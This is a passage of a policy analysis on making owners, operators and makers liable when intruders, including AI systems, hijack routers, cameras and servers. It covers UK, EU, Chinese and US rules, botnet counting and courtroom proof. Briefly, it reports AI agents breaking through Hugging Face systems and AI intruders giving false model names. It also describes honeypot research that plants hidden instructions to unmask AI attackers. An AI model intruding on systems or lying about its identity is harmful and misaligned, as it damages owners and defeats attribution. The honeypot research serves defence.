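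The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require organizations to report incidents that could have a significant impact, including some that have not yet disrupted anything. It would raise the maximum fine for serious breaches to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* lists the kinds of organizations the bill would newly regulate: data centres, critical suppliers, companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and "large load controllers", which can remotely switch large amounts of electricity demand on or off.

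As introduced, the Bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so these thresholds equal about 100 and 1,000 servers. A company could own 900 of these servers for its own use and stay outside the data-centre rules, even though an intruder who took them all would have nearly as many as the AI in the earlier example needed. Still, the Bill would cover some private data centres that NIS2 leaves out.

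The Commons debated the Bill's remaining stages on June 16, 2026, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). ComplianceHub (2026) reported that the Bill would reach committee stage in the Lords on September 1 and probably become law late in the year, with most of its duties not taking effect until around 2028.

### China's double investigation

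When an organization is hacked, Chinese police sometimes investigate whether it met its security duties, as well as investigating the hacker. This practice is known as *yi an shuang cha*, or "one case, two investigations". In an early case in 2017, police in Yibin fined a teacher-training centre 10,000 yuan and its head 5,000 yuan after hackers broke into its poorly protected website.

China's approach resembles owner liability more closely than the European rules do, because a break-in can itself lead the police to the owner. The duties are also much broader. Greenberg Traurig explain that China's Cybersecurity Law applies to any business that uses a public or private network, and requires it to put somebody in charge of security and keep security logs for at least six months.

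It is harder to show that organizations are fined when an intruder uses their systems against others. *网络安全行政执法案例*, by the security company Qianxin, counted 1,026 published enforcement cases between January 2019 and May 2020. Those cases range from data theft to defaced websites, so the total doesn't show how many organizations were punished for harm to outsiders. More recent fines concern data that companies failed to protect. MLex's *Tech company in China's Hainan fined for cybersecurity, data-security lapses* (2025) reports that a firm in Hainan was fined 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. MLex's *Tech company in China's Zhejiang fined over data breach amid broader online crackdown* reports that a company in Hangzhou was later fined the same amount. Neither is a clear example of a company punished because its hijacked machines attacked someone.

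In November 2026, the Ministry of Public Security published ten hacking cases, including several hijackings, in which only the suspected criminals appear as targets of enforcement. Xinhua's *净网专项行动丨公安部网安局发布依法严厉打击黑客犯罪10起典型案例* (2026) describes a gang in Mianyang that broke into a company's AI servers, took access keys and sold them. The company could have been investigated separately, but the announcement doesn't mention it. In Nanjing, another gang bought used routers, installed malware and resold them to build a botnet. Fining the buyers would have been pointless, since they had no practical way to know the routers were infected.

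China raised its fines on January 1, 2026, when amendments to the law took effect. According to LexBlog, the maximum for general security breaches rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for others. The highest range, 2 to 10 million yuan, depends on how serious the consequences are, so two equally careless operators may pay very different fines because one was luckier. In that range, the managers responsible also owe 200,000 to 1 million yuan each (Haynes Boone, 2026). The law firm thinks a new power to shut down websites and apps after severe incidents may deter operators more than any fine. Authorities can also now reduce or waive penalties for operators who quickly fix the problem.

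### Removing old equipment from US agencies

In February 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported network equipment, including the gateways that staff use to log in from outside (Binding Operational Directive 26-02). Fining the agencies would make little sense, because one part of the government would be paying another.

Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out the deadlines. Agencies had to install available updates immediately, unless this would interrupt critical work, and list the affected devices within three months. They have one year to remove devices whose support had already ended and 18 months to remove the other identified devices. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* reports that the full programme runs for 24 months and that CISA's list of unsupported devices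 is not public. The first removal deadline is in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether agencies will meet it.

Federal agencies have faced similar deadlines since 2021 for fixing flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security from outside, found in 2024 that federal agencies met those deadlines more often than other organizations. Agencies differ from companies, but this is some evidence that specific instructions with deadlines work.

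### Whether operators became more secure

The number of reported incidents is a bad measure of whether any of these rules work. It will probably rise when Britain widens its definition of a reportable incident, even if security improves. It may also fall because operators have become better at keeping quiet about incidents.

Suppose a company discovers that an intruder has been using its servers. If it reports this, there is a 30 percent chance that the regulator will fine it £1 million for poor security, an expected cost of £300,000. If it hides the incident, there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator will find out and fine it £2 million, an expected cost of £200,000. The company therefore expects to save £100,000 by staying silent. If the regulator halved the security fine for anyone who reported promptly, the expected cost of reporting would fall to £150,000, less than that of hiding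 the incident. Under NIS2, notification alone must not increase an organization's liability, but the regulator can still fine it for the weakness that the report reveals.

Researchers could learn more by scanning networks from outside, as Japan does, and counting unsupported devices and unpatched flaws. Europe's delays may help, because researchers could compare hospitals in countries that adopted NIS2 early with similar hospitals in the four countries the Commission took to court. They could also compare companies just above and just below the 50-employee threshold. External scans would miss weak internal controls, like the ones that let OpenAI's agents move through Hugging Face, but they don't depend on organizations reporting their own failures.

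### Choosing operators by their machines

The European and British rules mostly select organizations by the service they provide, because governments want to keep hospitals open and electricity flowing. But what servers normally do makes no difference to an AI looking for computing power. A rule against hijacking should therefore cover anyone who runs more than a certain number of AI-grade servers, including a university or company that uses them only for its own research. A threshold of 100 servers would exempt households and almost all small firms.

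Operators above the threshold could register their equipment, let the regulator scan it and pay for occasional inspections to find what a scan can't detect. The regulator should be able to fine them before any attack and order a dangerous machine offline at once. Operators should still be liable to victims after an attack, since a company that has passed an inspection may know about a weakness that the inspector missed.

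## Putting the duty on makers: British and European product rules and how they are enforced

The main alternative to making households liable is to regulate the companies that make routers. Nobody can register and inspect the router in every home, but there are far fewer manufacturers, and they choose the password and software that each router ships with. Britain has had rules for manufacturers since April 2024, and the EU's stricter ones apply in stages up to December 2027.

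### Britain's three requirements

Britain's rules come from the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, or PSTI Act, and from regulations made under it. Since April 29, 2024, makers of consumer products that connect to the internet or another network have had to meet three requirements. They can't use one default password for every device, or a password that is easy to guess. They must also publish a way for people to report security flaws and the minimum period for which the product will get security updates.

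The password requirement would have kept out the original Mirai but not the later version that exploited a flaw in home routers. The update requirement sets no minimum period, so a company can sell a camera with three months of updates if it publishes that fact.

Importers and retailers have duties too, so the regulator can approach them when the maker is abroad. But the Act covers only some of the equipment an AI might hijack. The government's guidance, *Regulations*, lists exemptions for medical devices, smart meters, electric vehicle chargers, most desktop and laptop computers and, since February 2025, cars and several other kinds of vehicle. The Act also leaves out much of the equipment made for businesses. The government has proposed a code of practice for this equipment, according to techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026).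 The Act therefore does little about AI-grade servers, for which Buterin's argument is strongest.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national product regulator, enforces the Act. The maximum penalty is £10 million or, for companies with more than £250 million in worldwide revenue, 4 percent of that revenue, according to OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024). A company that still hasn't complied by the penalty's deadline can owe up to another £20,000 a day. OPSS can also order a company to stop selling a product or recall it.

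### Many checks and no published penalty

Many makers were not ready shortly before the rules began. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) identified 394 manufacturers of connected products on the British market, but only 33 took part in its survey. Of those 33, 52 percent had met the password requirement for all their products, 58 percent had published a contact for reporting flaws, and 27 percent had published update periods. Excluding firms that thought a requirement didn't apply to them raises the password figure to about 63 percent and the update figure to about 35 percent.

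Compliance across the whole market was probably lower, because some companies refused to take part for fear of the consequences of admitting a breach. The researchers also looked for public evidence about 70 companies. They judged that 46 percent fully or partly met the password requirement, and they couldn't tell whether another 49 percent had published an update period. At least 85 percent of the surveyed makers expected to meet each requirement in time, but no later survey seems to show whether they did.

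In the year to March 2026, OPSS completed more than 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 makers' policies for handling reported flaws, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. It bought smart locks, thermostats, plugs and children's devices to test. This is a reasonable start in a market where DSIT's researchers had counted 1,024 products and knew they had missed many on online marketplaces. But OPSS does not say how many products passed.

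OPSS publishes the formal notices and penalties it issues, and its lists contain none under the PSTI Act from April 2024 to March 2026. Through September 2025, it acted mainly over stoves, wrongly labelled batteries, glass, toys, plywood and yacht timber. In October 2025 it stopped a company from supplying a network cable, but only because the cable burned more readily than the company had declared. OPSS may have acted under the PSTI Act since March 2026, because its index had not been updated past that month when checked in June.

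The lists don't prove that makers ignore the PSTI Act. OPSS describes a year spent advising companies and gathering evidence for later enforcement, and some firms may have fixed problems when asked. But OPSS has been much tougher on makers of heat-soaked toughened glass. It inspected 28 of them without warning, found that none could at first produce a compliant declaration of performance, and served nine notices prohibiting sales. A maker of cheap cameras who read the lists might reasonably conclude that ignoring the Act was fairly safe.

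Suppose such a maker would save £300,000 by ignoring the Act. If it expected a £10 million penalty, a chance of being penalised of just over 3 percent would be enough to make it comply. With a more realistic penalty of £1 million, the chance would have to exceed 30 percent. OPSS could put more pressure on makers by naming the products that failed its tests, which it can do without formal action.

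The government is now reviewing the Act. In August 2026 the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, invited its members to tell officials what the rules had cost, how they had affected consumers and how Britain should respond to the EU's newer law. No findings seem to be public yet.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's newer law is the Cyber Resilience Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including equipment for businesses. Its main requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

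Makers will have to assess security risks while they design a product, and they can't sell it with a known flaw that attackers could exploit. The product has to arrive with secure settings and keep out unauthorized users. Where appropriate, it must install security updates automatically unless the owner turns this off. Makers must also minimize the harm the product could do to services on other devices or networks, which is the kind of harm hijacked equipment causes. For example, a camera that could contact only its maker's servers would be of little use in an attack on a hospital.

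Most makers can check their own products, but routers, security cameras and smart locks need an independent check unless the maker follows the relevant European standards.

The Act also sets a minimum support period, which the PSTI Act does not. Makers must deal with flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. The Act's introduction names routers among the products that should usually get more than five years. Makers must tell buyers the month and year when support ends. Where feasible, the product must also display a message to its owner when that date arrives.

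Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a router that goes on the market before December 11, 2027 is generally exempt from those requirements unless somebody substantially modifies it later.

Makers already have one duty, which also covers older products. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, so a maker that never produces either never faces that deadline. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification, according to NCSC Ireland's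 *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

The reports go through one online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The agency's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* shows that it upgraded the platform in November. ENISA does not appear to have published a count of reports yet.

Reporting will help most with slow attacks. An early warning filed after 24 hours would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, but it could still have protected other companies with the same flaw.

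Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that makers must also warn affected users, but can decide whom to tell based on the risk instead of telling the public. If owners had a duty to act, the deadline could run from this warning. But a company that sells cameras through shops may not know who owns them. Internet providers know who their customers are but may not know which cameras they have, so makers and providers would need to cooperate.

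The Commission's guidance on the Act, published on July 27, 2026, doesn't bind the courts. In *Four clocks, one incident*, Chatzitheodorou warns that a single incident can now start four separate EU reporting deadlines, and that authorities may treat the first report as the official version and judge everything the company says later against it. That gives makers a reason to write cautious first reports, even though the people trying to contain an attack need detail.

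### When victims can sue the maker

The fines under both Acts don't compensate victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, fills part of this gap by making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It explicitly covers software and AI, as Inside Privacy notes, and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

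A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Makers can usually escape liability if the defect arose after the sale, but not if it comes from a missing security update that was within their control. They also can't reduce what they owe the victim on the grounds that a hacker exploited the flaw. Courts must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act could eventually help victims win.

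The maker is not liable if it supplied an update and the owner didn't install it. This is fair in a simple case, but it gives makers a reason to leave installation to the owner. Rules like the one requiring automatic updates are therefore necessary even where victims can sue.

The Directive also leaves out many of the people and organizations that botnets harm, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses. The table shows how these limits apply to people affected by an attack through insecure routers.

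| Victim | Loss | Claim against the router's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | £2 million from the outage | No, because it is an organization |
| Patient | Injury from delayed treatment | Possibly, if the router was defective and caused the injury |
| Self-employed trader | Lost sales | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Photographer | Destroyed work files | No, because the files were for professional use |
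| Family | Destroyed private photographs | Possibly, if the defect caused the loss |

The hospital could still sue the maker for negligence under national law, but it might face the same problems over duty and financial loss as the American pharmacy. The Directive is much more useful for the catastrophes that worried Buterin. If an AI used an insecure laboratory machine to help make a pathogen, the people it injured could claim from the machine's maker without proving fault, though they would still have to link their illness to the defect.

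Makers may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This might protect a company against claims over some unknown software flaws, but it will protect fewer companies as AI gets better at finding flaws. Countries can treat the defence differently, and Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany will mostly keep it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

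According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws by late summer. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. More countries may have finished since. Even where the law is ready, it covers only newly marketed products, so Wolf Theiss expects court decisions to take some time (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

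### American rules on devices and routers

California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features since January 1, 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, either a unique factory password or a requirement that the user set up a new login before first use counts as reasonable. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so a hospital couldn't sue under it. The law doesn't specifically require updates.

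Federal action has focused more on where routers come from. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered banning new sales by TP-Link, a large router company founded in China. In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made consumer routers unless defence or homeland security officials grant an exemption. Households can keep their existing routers, and shops can still sell models the commission had already approved.

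Restrictions like these might prevent a foreign government from hiding something in new routers. They do much less about neglected ones, such as the unsupported routers from two American brands, Cisco and Netgear, that the FBI cleaned remotely.

### Routers already in people's homes

New product rules take years to affect most of the equipment in use. Suppose households keep each router for ten years, and the ages of the million routers in the hospital example are evenly spread. If every router sold from the end of 2027 were impossible to hijack, households would replace 100,000 vulnerable ones each year. An intruder who hijacks one vulnerable router in fifty would control 20,000 at first, and at least the 10,000 needed for the attack until about the end of 2032.

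Owner liability could shorten this period if it made people replace old routers sooner. If it doubled the rate of replacement, the intruder would have fewer than 10,000 routers left after two and a half years instead of five. The hospital loses £2 million a year, so it would save £5 million. Replacing the routers early would cost less than their full price, because the oldest would go first and their owners would have bought new ones soon anyway. For a £60 router that lasts ten years, buying the next one a year early costs about £6. Half a million households would replace their routers an average of 1.25 years early, at a total cost of £3.75 million.

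The benefit is slightly larger than the cost, but it disappears if the new routers also have serious flaws. The Dutch and Japanese evidence also gives little reason to expect the threat of damages to double the replacement rate. A programme that paid people to return the oldest routers would probably have a better chance of doing so.

### Makers that disappear

Some makers will have gone out of business by the time someone finds a flaw in their products. DSIT's researchers found that companies enter and leave the British market fairly quickly, and that 88 percent of brands were on sale through online marketplaces, where sellers can disappear without having to close a physical shop. An importer or retailer can stop selling a defunct company's camera, but usually can't write an update for it.

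Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that is closing down and can no longer comply must first warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. Owners would then at least know to expect no more updates. To fund further updates, a government could make companies leave a deposit for each device. In the earlier example, patching a million routers cost £200,000 a year, so a deposit of £1 per router would cover five years.

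The deposit works badly for small makers. A company that sold 10,000 cameras would leave only £10,000, even though writing updates for 10,000 cameras can cost nearly as much as writing them for a million. Such companies could build their products on software that a larger firm maintains. If they don't, and then go out of business, owners have to disconnect or replace their cameras.

### Updates that owners don't install

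Automatic updates will patch many routers whose owners never look at the settings, but not all. Some owners switch updates off because an earlier one broke something. Others leave the device disconnected for months, or own an older one that they have to update by downloading a file and installing it by hand. In the Dutch trial, even customers who had read a warning rarely reported installing an update.

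If an intruder injures somebody using a device whose owner has not installed an available update, the maker can answer that it supplied the update. Unless the owner is liable, the victim may then have nobody to claim from except the intruder. This is the strongest argument for keeping some owner liability alongside maker duties. It applies best to owners who deliberately turned updates off or ignored a clear warning to install one, and is much weaker for a family whose router gave no notice of an update.

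### Whether liable owners would buy safer products

Owners who expect to be liable might also choose products with longer support, which would reward the makers that offer it. Suppose a household plans to keep its next router for seven years and can pay £50 for one with two years of updates or £60 for one with seven. Without liability, it has little reason to pay the extra £10. If it had to replace a router as soon as support ended, the £50 router would cost £25 a year and the £60 router about £8.60.

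A household that has to act only after a notice is under much less pressure. If intruders hijack one in fifty unsupported routers each year, the household's router has about a 10 percent chance of being hijacked in the five years after support ends. Even if every hijacking led to a notice, the expected cost of replacing the router would be about £5, half of what the household saved by choosing it.

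An internet provider that buys 100,000 routers for its customers has more reason to pay for longer support. Once support ended, intruders would hijack about 2,000 of the routers a year. If the provider owed £100 in damages and spent £15 on quarantine for each one, it would lose £230,000 a year, or £1.15 million over five years. Routers with seven years of updates would cost £1 million more upfront, so the provider would choose those. It can also ask a maker for longer support before signing the contract, which no household can do.

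Buyers can compare support periods only if makers publish them, and fewer of the surveyed makers had met the requirement to do so than had met either of the other two requirements. A government that wants liable owners to choose safer products should therefore enforce the publication requirement first.

Owner liability could also reward makers for ending support early. Suppose the maker of the million routers stops patching them and saves £200,000 a year. If providers then tell 20,000 owners to replace hijacked routers, and half buy the same brand at £60, the maker gains £600,000 in sales. To remove this reward, the law could make the maker pay for the replacement if it ended support before the date it had published, or within five years of the sale. After that the household would pay, unless it had bought the router before makers had to publish a date.

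## Proving that a machine was hijacked

Owners will take a liability rule seriously only if victims can prove a case against them. After the attack, the hospital has a list of internet addresses and the times each one sent traffic. To win against the owner of a particular router, the hospital has to show that the router took part, that an intruder was controlling it, and that the owner's carelessness let the intruder in. Under Buterin's version, it also has to show that the intruder was an AI. Civil courts usually require each of these to be more likely than not, which is a lower standard than in criminal court but still hard to meet with a list of addresses.

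### From a traffic log to a household

A device can put a false source address on the traffic it sends. Internet providers can block such traffic, but not all do. CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* reports that 202 of the 777 networks volunteers tested from connections without address sharing let out at least some forged traffic.

Forged source addresses are less of a problem with some of the largest recent botnets. Dobbins (2025), in *ASERT Threat Summary*, explains that Aisuru and similar descendants of Mirai can't forge addresses, because the malware lacks the necessary privileges on the device and most home networks filter forged traffic. Providers can therefore trace these attacks to their customers. Radware's *Was it Aisuru?* calls source addresses fundamentally unreliable, since direct floods typically use random or forged ones. Dobbins describes one family of botnets and Radware describes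 attacks in general, so the hospital would need an expert to say which description fits its attack. A log of completed web requests is better evidence than a log of single packets, because the sender has to receive a reply to complete a request.

Even a genuine address can lead to the wrong household, because providers keep reassigning addresses. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, by Böck, Levin and colleagues, reports that two-thirds of Deutsche Telekom's addresses lasted 24 hours in 2018 data. Suppose every router in the hospital case gets a new address once a day, at a time that varies between households, and the hospital's clock is five minutes wrong. About one router in 288 would change address between the true time and the recorded time, so the provider would name the wrong customer for roughly 70 of the 20,000 routers.

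Hundreds or even thousands of customers can also share one address at the same time. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that providers short of addresses arrange this, usually without the customers knowing. A customer can then be identified only if the hospital logged the port number of each connection as well as the address, and the provider recorded which customer was using that port. Websites already make mistakes about shared addresses. Giotsas and Fayed found that websites using Cloudflare restricted traffic from these addresses three times as often as traffic from others, although that traffic was no more likely to come from bots. Sharing is especially common in Africa and parts of Asia, so a court that relied on addresses alone would make most of its mistakes about people there.

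The provider's records may be gone by the time anybody asks for them. The EU has had no common rule on keeping them since its Court of Justice struck down the old one in 2014. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that some member states don't require providers to keep such records, while Italy in effect requires them to keep traffic data for 72 months in serious cases. A German government bill that reached parliament in June would require providers to keep records of which customer had which address for three months (Nicolas, 2026, *Bundesregierung*). Parliament had still not decided on it in mid-November.

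### Whether an intruder was in control

Even if the hospital identifies the right household, inspecting the router may not help much. A restart removes Mirai and erases the short log that home routers typically keep in memory. Many cameras keep no useful log. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) studied two later botnets, Hajime and Mozi, and concluded that restarts caused most of the daily turnover of devices in them. A router that is clean when inspected may therefore have been infected on the day of the attack. If the inspection does find malware, it may have arrived after the attack, since Dobbins notes that new botnets often take over devices that police have freed from old ones.

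Some owners let strangers use their internet connections for money, so finding bandwidth-selling software on a machine doesn't by itself prove that the machine was hijacked. Kimwolf, a botnet closely related to Aisuru, mainly hijacked Android TV boxes. According to The Hacker News (2025), more than 96 percent of its commands concerned relaying other people's traffic, and its operators also installed ByteConnect, a software kit that device owners can use to sell their spare bandwidth. If the owner of a TV box installed the kit, nobody hijacked the box, though the owner may be liable on other grounds.

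The best evidence usually comes from the intruder's control server. If the same address appears in that server's records and the hospital's log in the same minute, malware somewhere behind that address is by far the most likely explanation. The malware could still be on a lodger's TV box rather than the router, because Kimwolf could infect devices behind the home network's protection, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as a new way of spreading.

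A device's membership in a botnet doesn't prove that it took part in a particular attack either. A cloud company counted 450,000 addresses in an attack on November 23, 2025 that involved the Kimwolf botnet. Less than two weeks later, researchers saw 1.83 million Kimwolf addresses in one day, so most of the hijacked devices may have taken no part in the November attack.

### Which mistake let the intruder in

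A neglected camera may have a factory password and several unpatched flaws. Unless somebody recorded the break-in, the hospital can only infer which weakness the intruder used, based on how the botnet normally spreads.

The date of the break-in can matter as much as the method. Krebs on Security reports that on January 2, 2026, the security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw behind Kimwolf's rapid growth. The owner of a TV box that Kimwolf hijacked in December could hardly have known about the flaw, but an owner who received a warning in January and lost control of the box in February has much less excuse. But the control server's records show only when a device connected, which may be long after the intruder got in.

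A household duty that starts with a notice avoids much of this difficulty. The hospital would need the provider's record that the customer saw the warning and evidence that malicious traffic continued after the deadline, but not proof of how the intruder first got in.

### How investigators count hijacked devices

Malware has to find its control server, often by looking up a domain name stored in its code. If researchers register that name first, or police seize it under a warrant, they can direct it to a computer of their own and record every device that connects. *Kimwolf Exposed* describes how XLab, a research group at Qianxin, took over one of the Kimwolf malware's domains around the start of December 2025. XLab counted only connections that matched the malware's own format, so ordinary visitors didn't inflate the total.

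XLab recorded 1.36 million IP addresses on December 3, 1.83 million on December 4 and 1.5 million on December 5. It saw about 2.7 million different addresses over the three days, but warned that this was not a count of devices, because home IP addresses change.

Böck and colleagues offer a way to correct for this. If a device keeps each address for an average of *d* hours and researchers watch for *T* hours, they will see it under about 1 + *T*/*d* addresses. Dividing the number of addresses by this figure gives an estimate of the number of devices. The table applies the formula to XLab's three days, assuming for simplicity that every device stayed online and kept each address for the same length of time.

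| Time each address lasts | Addresses per device in three days | Devices behind 2.7 million addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.0 | 0.68 million |
| 3 days | 2.0 | 1.35 million |
| 7 days | 1.4 | 1.89 million |
| 30 days | 1.1 | 2.45 million |

Other errors make the count too low. XLab controlled only some of the servers, and people switch TV boxes off at night. Several infected boxes in one home would also appear as one address. The count peaked on December 4 partly because somebody else had disabled some of the other servers, which sent more devices to XLab's. XLab concluded that the true number exceeded 1.8 million and called this estimate conservative. XLab may be right, but the table suggests that address changes alone could have inflated the count by a million or more.

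Infected machines in a peer-to-peer botnet pass commands to each other, so there is no central server to seize. This makes these botnets harder to count and to stop. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that one such botnet, Sality, avoided a complete shutdown this way for most of its life.

Police figures can be even harder to check. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports more than three million hijacked devices but doesn't explain how they were counted. XLab had found Aisuru and Kimwolf on the same devices, so adding together a separate total for each botnet would count some devices twice.

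These errors could affect what each owner pays. In an earlier study that Böck and colleagues cite, counting daily addresses overstated the size of the Torpig botnet by 36.5 percent. The same error would raise the count of routers in the hospital example from 20,000 to 27,300 and reduce an equal share of the loss from £100 to about £73.

### Whether the intruder was an AI

The traffic that hit the hospital would look the same whether a person or an AI had given the command. Any sign of an AI is more likely to be in the records of the break-in, the control server or the company that runs the model. Even OpenAI, which had its own logs, was slow to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. If somebody runs an open-weight model on a private server, there may be no company with logs.

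Researchers have tried to identify AI intruders with honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to attract attackers. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an earlier honeypot that hid instructions for AI models in its replies and timed the visitor's responses. A visitor that obeys such an instruction within seconds is probably an AI. But newer models often ignore hidden instructions, so a visitor that doesn't react could still be an AI.

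In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that make an intruder supply evidence about itself to get what it wants. One offers passwords and keys but first requires the intruder to name its AI model and write entries for an operator's log. The researchers then compare the wording with samples from known models. Together, the stated name and the wording identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time. A separate test identified the program running the model, from four candidates, in 92 percent of cases, using signals such as how long the program waited for a response before giving up.

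The names agents give would be risky evidence by themselves. In 32 percent of attacks, the agent gave at least one false name, and on one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed to be the same retired version of Claude. A court that believed those claims would blame Anthropic for other companies' models. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the names became useless, but the agents' wording still helped identify them.

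All the attackers in these tests were AIs, so the 90 percent figure doesn't measure how well the method distinguishes AIs from people. Suppose another test recognizes 90 percent of AI intruders and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If one intrusion in 20 is by an AI, then out of 2,000 intrusions the test would correctly flag 90 AIs and wrongly flag 95 people. A positive result would be wrong slightly more often than right, which isn't enough even for a civil court. The method also relies on decoys, which ordinary routers and office servers don't contain.

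Many intrusions will involve both, like the credential theft that Google investigated. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which investigators identified the model, DeepSeek, only because the attacker had accidentally exposed the session logs. The Justice Department says the operators of the four botnets sold access to other criminals, so an AI with some money could rent routers that a person had hijacked months earlier. It isn't clear whether Buterin's phrase "any equipment that an AI takes over" covers those routers.

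A statute should not require victims to prove that the intruder was an AI when they sue ordinary owners. Owners need the same precautions against human and AI intruders, and a victim shouldn't lose a case because the intruder hid its identity well. A requirement to prove AI involvement is more workable for the strict liability of large data centres, where the question is whether the intruder used the chips to run an AI, which the operator's own records may show.

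### Who should have to prove what

The simplest option is to leave the whole burden of proof on the victim. This protects innocent owners, but few victims would win. If the hospital has a 60 percent chance of identifying the right household, then a 70 percent chance of proving the hijack and a 50 percent chance of proving carelessness, it wins only 21 percent of the time, so a careless owner could reasonably expect to escape liability.

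A legislature could instead presume that the owner was careless if the device was unsupported or unpatched. The victim would then need to prove only the device's model and software version, but the presumption would apply to some of the wrong owners. Suppose an intruder uses a shared factory password to get into routers. The presumption would apply to owners of unsupported routers, even though no update would have kept the intruder out, but not to owners who had installed every update and kept the password. Owners should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that the intruder got in another way, but a household with no logs can't do that. Germany's presumption against the holder of an internet connection was easier to rebut, because the holder could name other people who had used the connection.

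Owners could also defeat the presumption by throwing the router away before anyone inspects it. Courts can generally hold it against someone if they deliberately destroy evidence. But official advice is to restart or replace an infected router, and a household shouldn't be penalized for following that advice. A firm, though, can reasonably be expected to copy its server's records before cleaning the server.

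The third option is to reward owners who keep logs. Without a reward, keeping logs can raise the amount an owner expects to pay. Suppose a firm's server has a 1 percent yearly chance of being used in an attack for which the firm might owe £500,000. If victims win one case in five when there are no logs, the expected cost is £1,000 a year. If logs raise their chances to one in two, the cost rises to £2,500, so the firm has a reason to stop keeping them. If the law made firms without logs prove that they had been careful, and four in five failed, having no logs would cost £4,000. Logs costing £1,000 a year would then be worth keeping, because the total would be £3,500. A firm that knows its security is terrible might still prefer to have no record of it, so large operators should have to keep logs.

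When the defendant is a household, the victim should have to prove carelessness, and a provider's record that the household ignored a notice should count as proof. Small firms can be presumed careless if they failed to fix a known flaw that the botnet was using, and larger operators should have to explain any missing logs. The victim should always have to prove that the defendant's equipment took part, because an owner whose address somebody misread has no way to prove that it didn't.

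### The privacy cost of better records

Better proof requires records about many people who have done nothing wrong. To identify one customer behind a shared address, a provider has to record port numbers for everyone who uses that address. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, argued that storing addresses and port numbers together may seriously interfere with privacy. Experts disagreed strongly about Germany's plan to store IP addresses at a parliamentary hearing in October, according to Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged parliament to reject the plan.

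There is little evidence that such records help. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2020 study for the European Commission in which police and prosecutors couldn't say reliably in how many cases the data had been decisive. The records are meant for criminal investigations, so a statute would have to let the hospital use them in a civil claim. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed general storage of IP addresses to identify copyright infringers, but only if providers keep different kinds of data strictly apart. Scholars disagree about how far that ruling extends.

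A "quick freeze" would be less intrusive, because the provider saves records only after somebody asks, and only for the addresses in question. A freeze suits a flood of traffic, which the hospital notices immediately, so it could send its list of addresses the same day. The provider could freeze the matching records and warn the customers itself, without giving the hospital any names until a court approved. A freeze works badly when a victim discovers a quiet break-in months later, because it can't save records the provider has already deleted.

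Company logs raise similar concerns, because they also show when employees worked and which customers connected. Operators can limit the harm by recording logins, connections and administrator commands but not the contents of messages, and by deleting the records after a fixed period. Six months, the minimum retention period under China's Cybersecurity Law, would be long enough for many investigations. Operators should also store the logs on a separate system, where an intruder who controls the server can't erase them.

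## Dividing the damages and making sure they are paid

Even if the hospital proves that all 20,000 routers took part in the attack and that every owner had been careless, it could still lose. Any 10,000 of the routers would have been enough to take its service offline, so each owner can truthfully say that switching off their one router would not have reduced the hospital's losses.

### When no single router makes a difference

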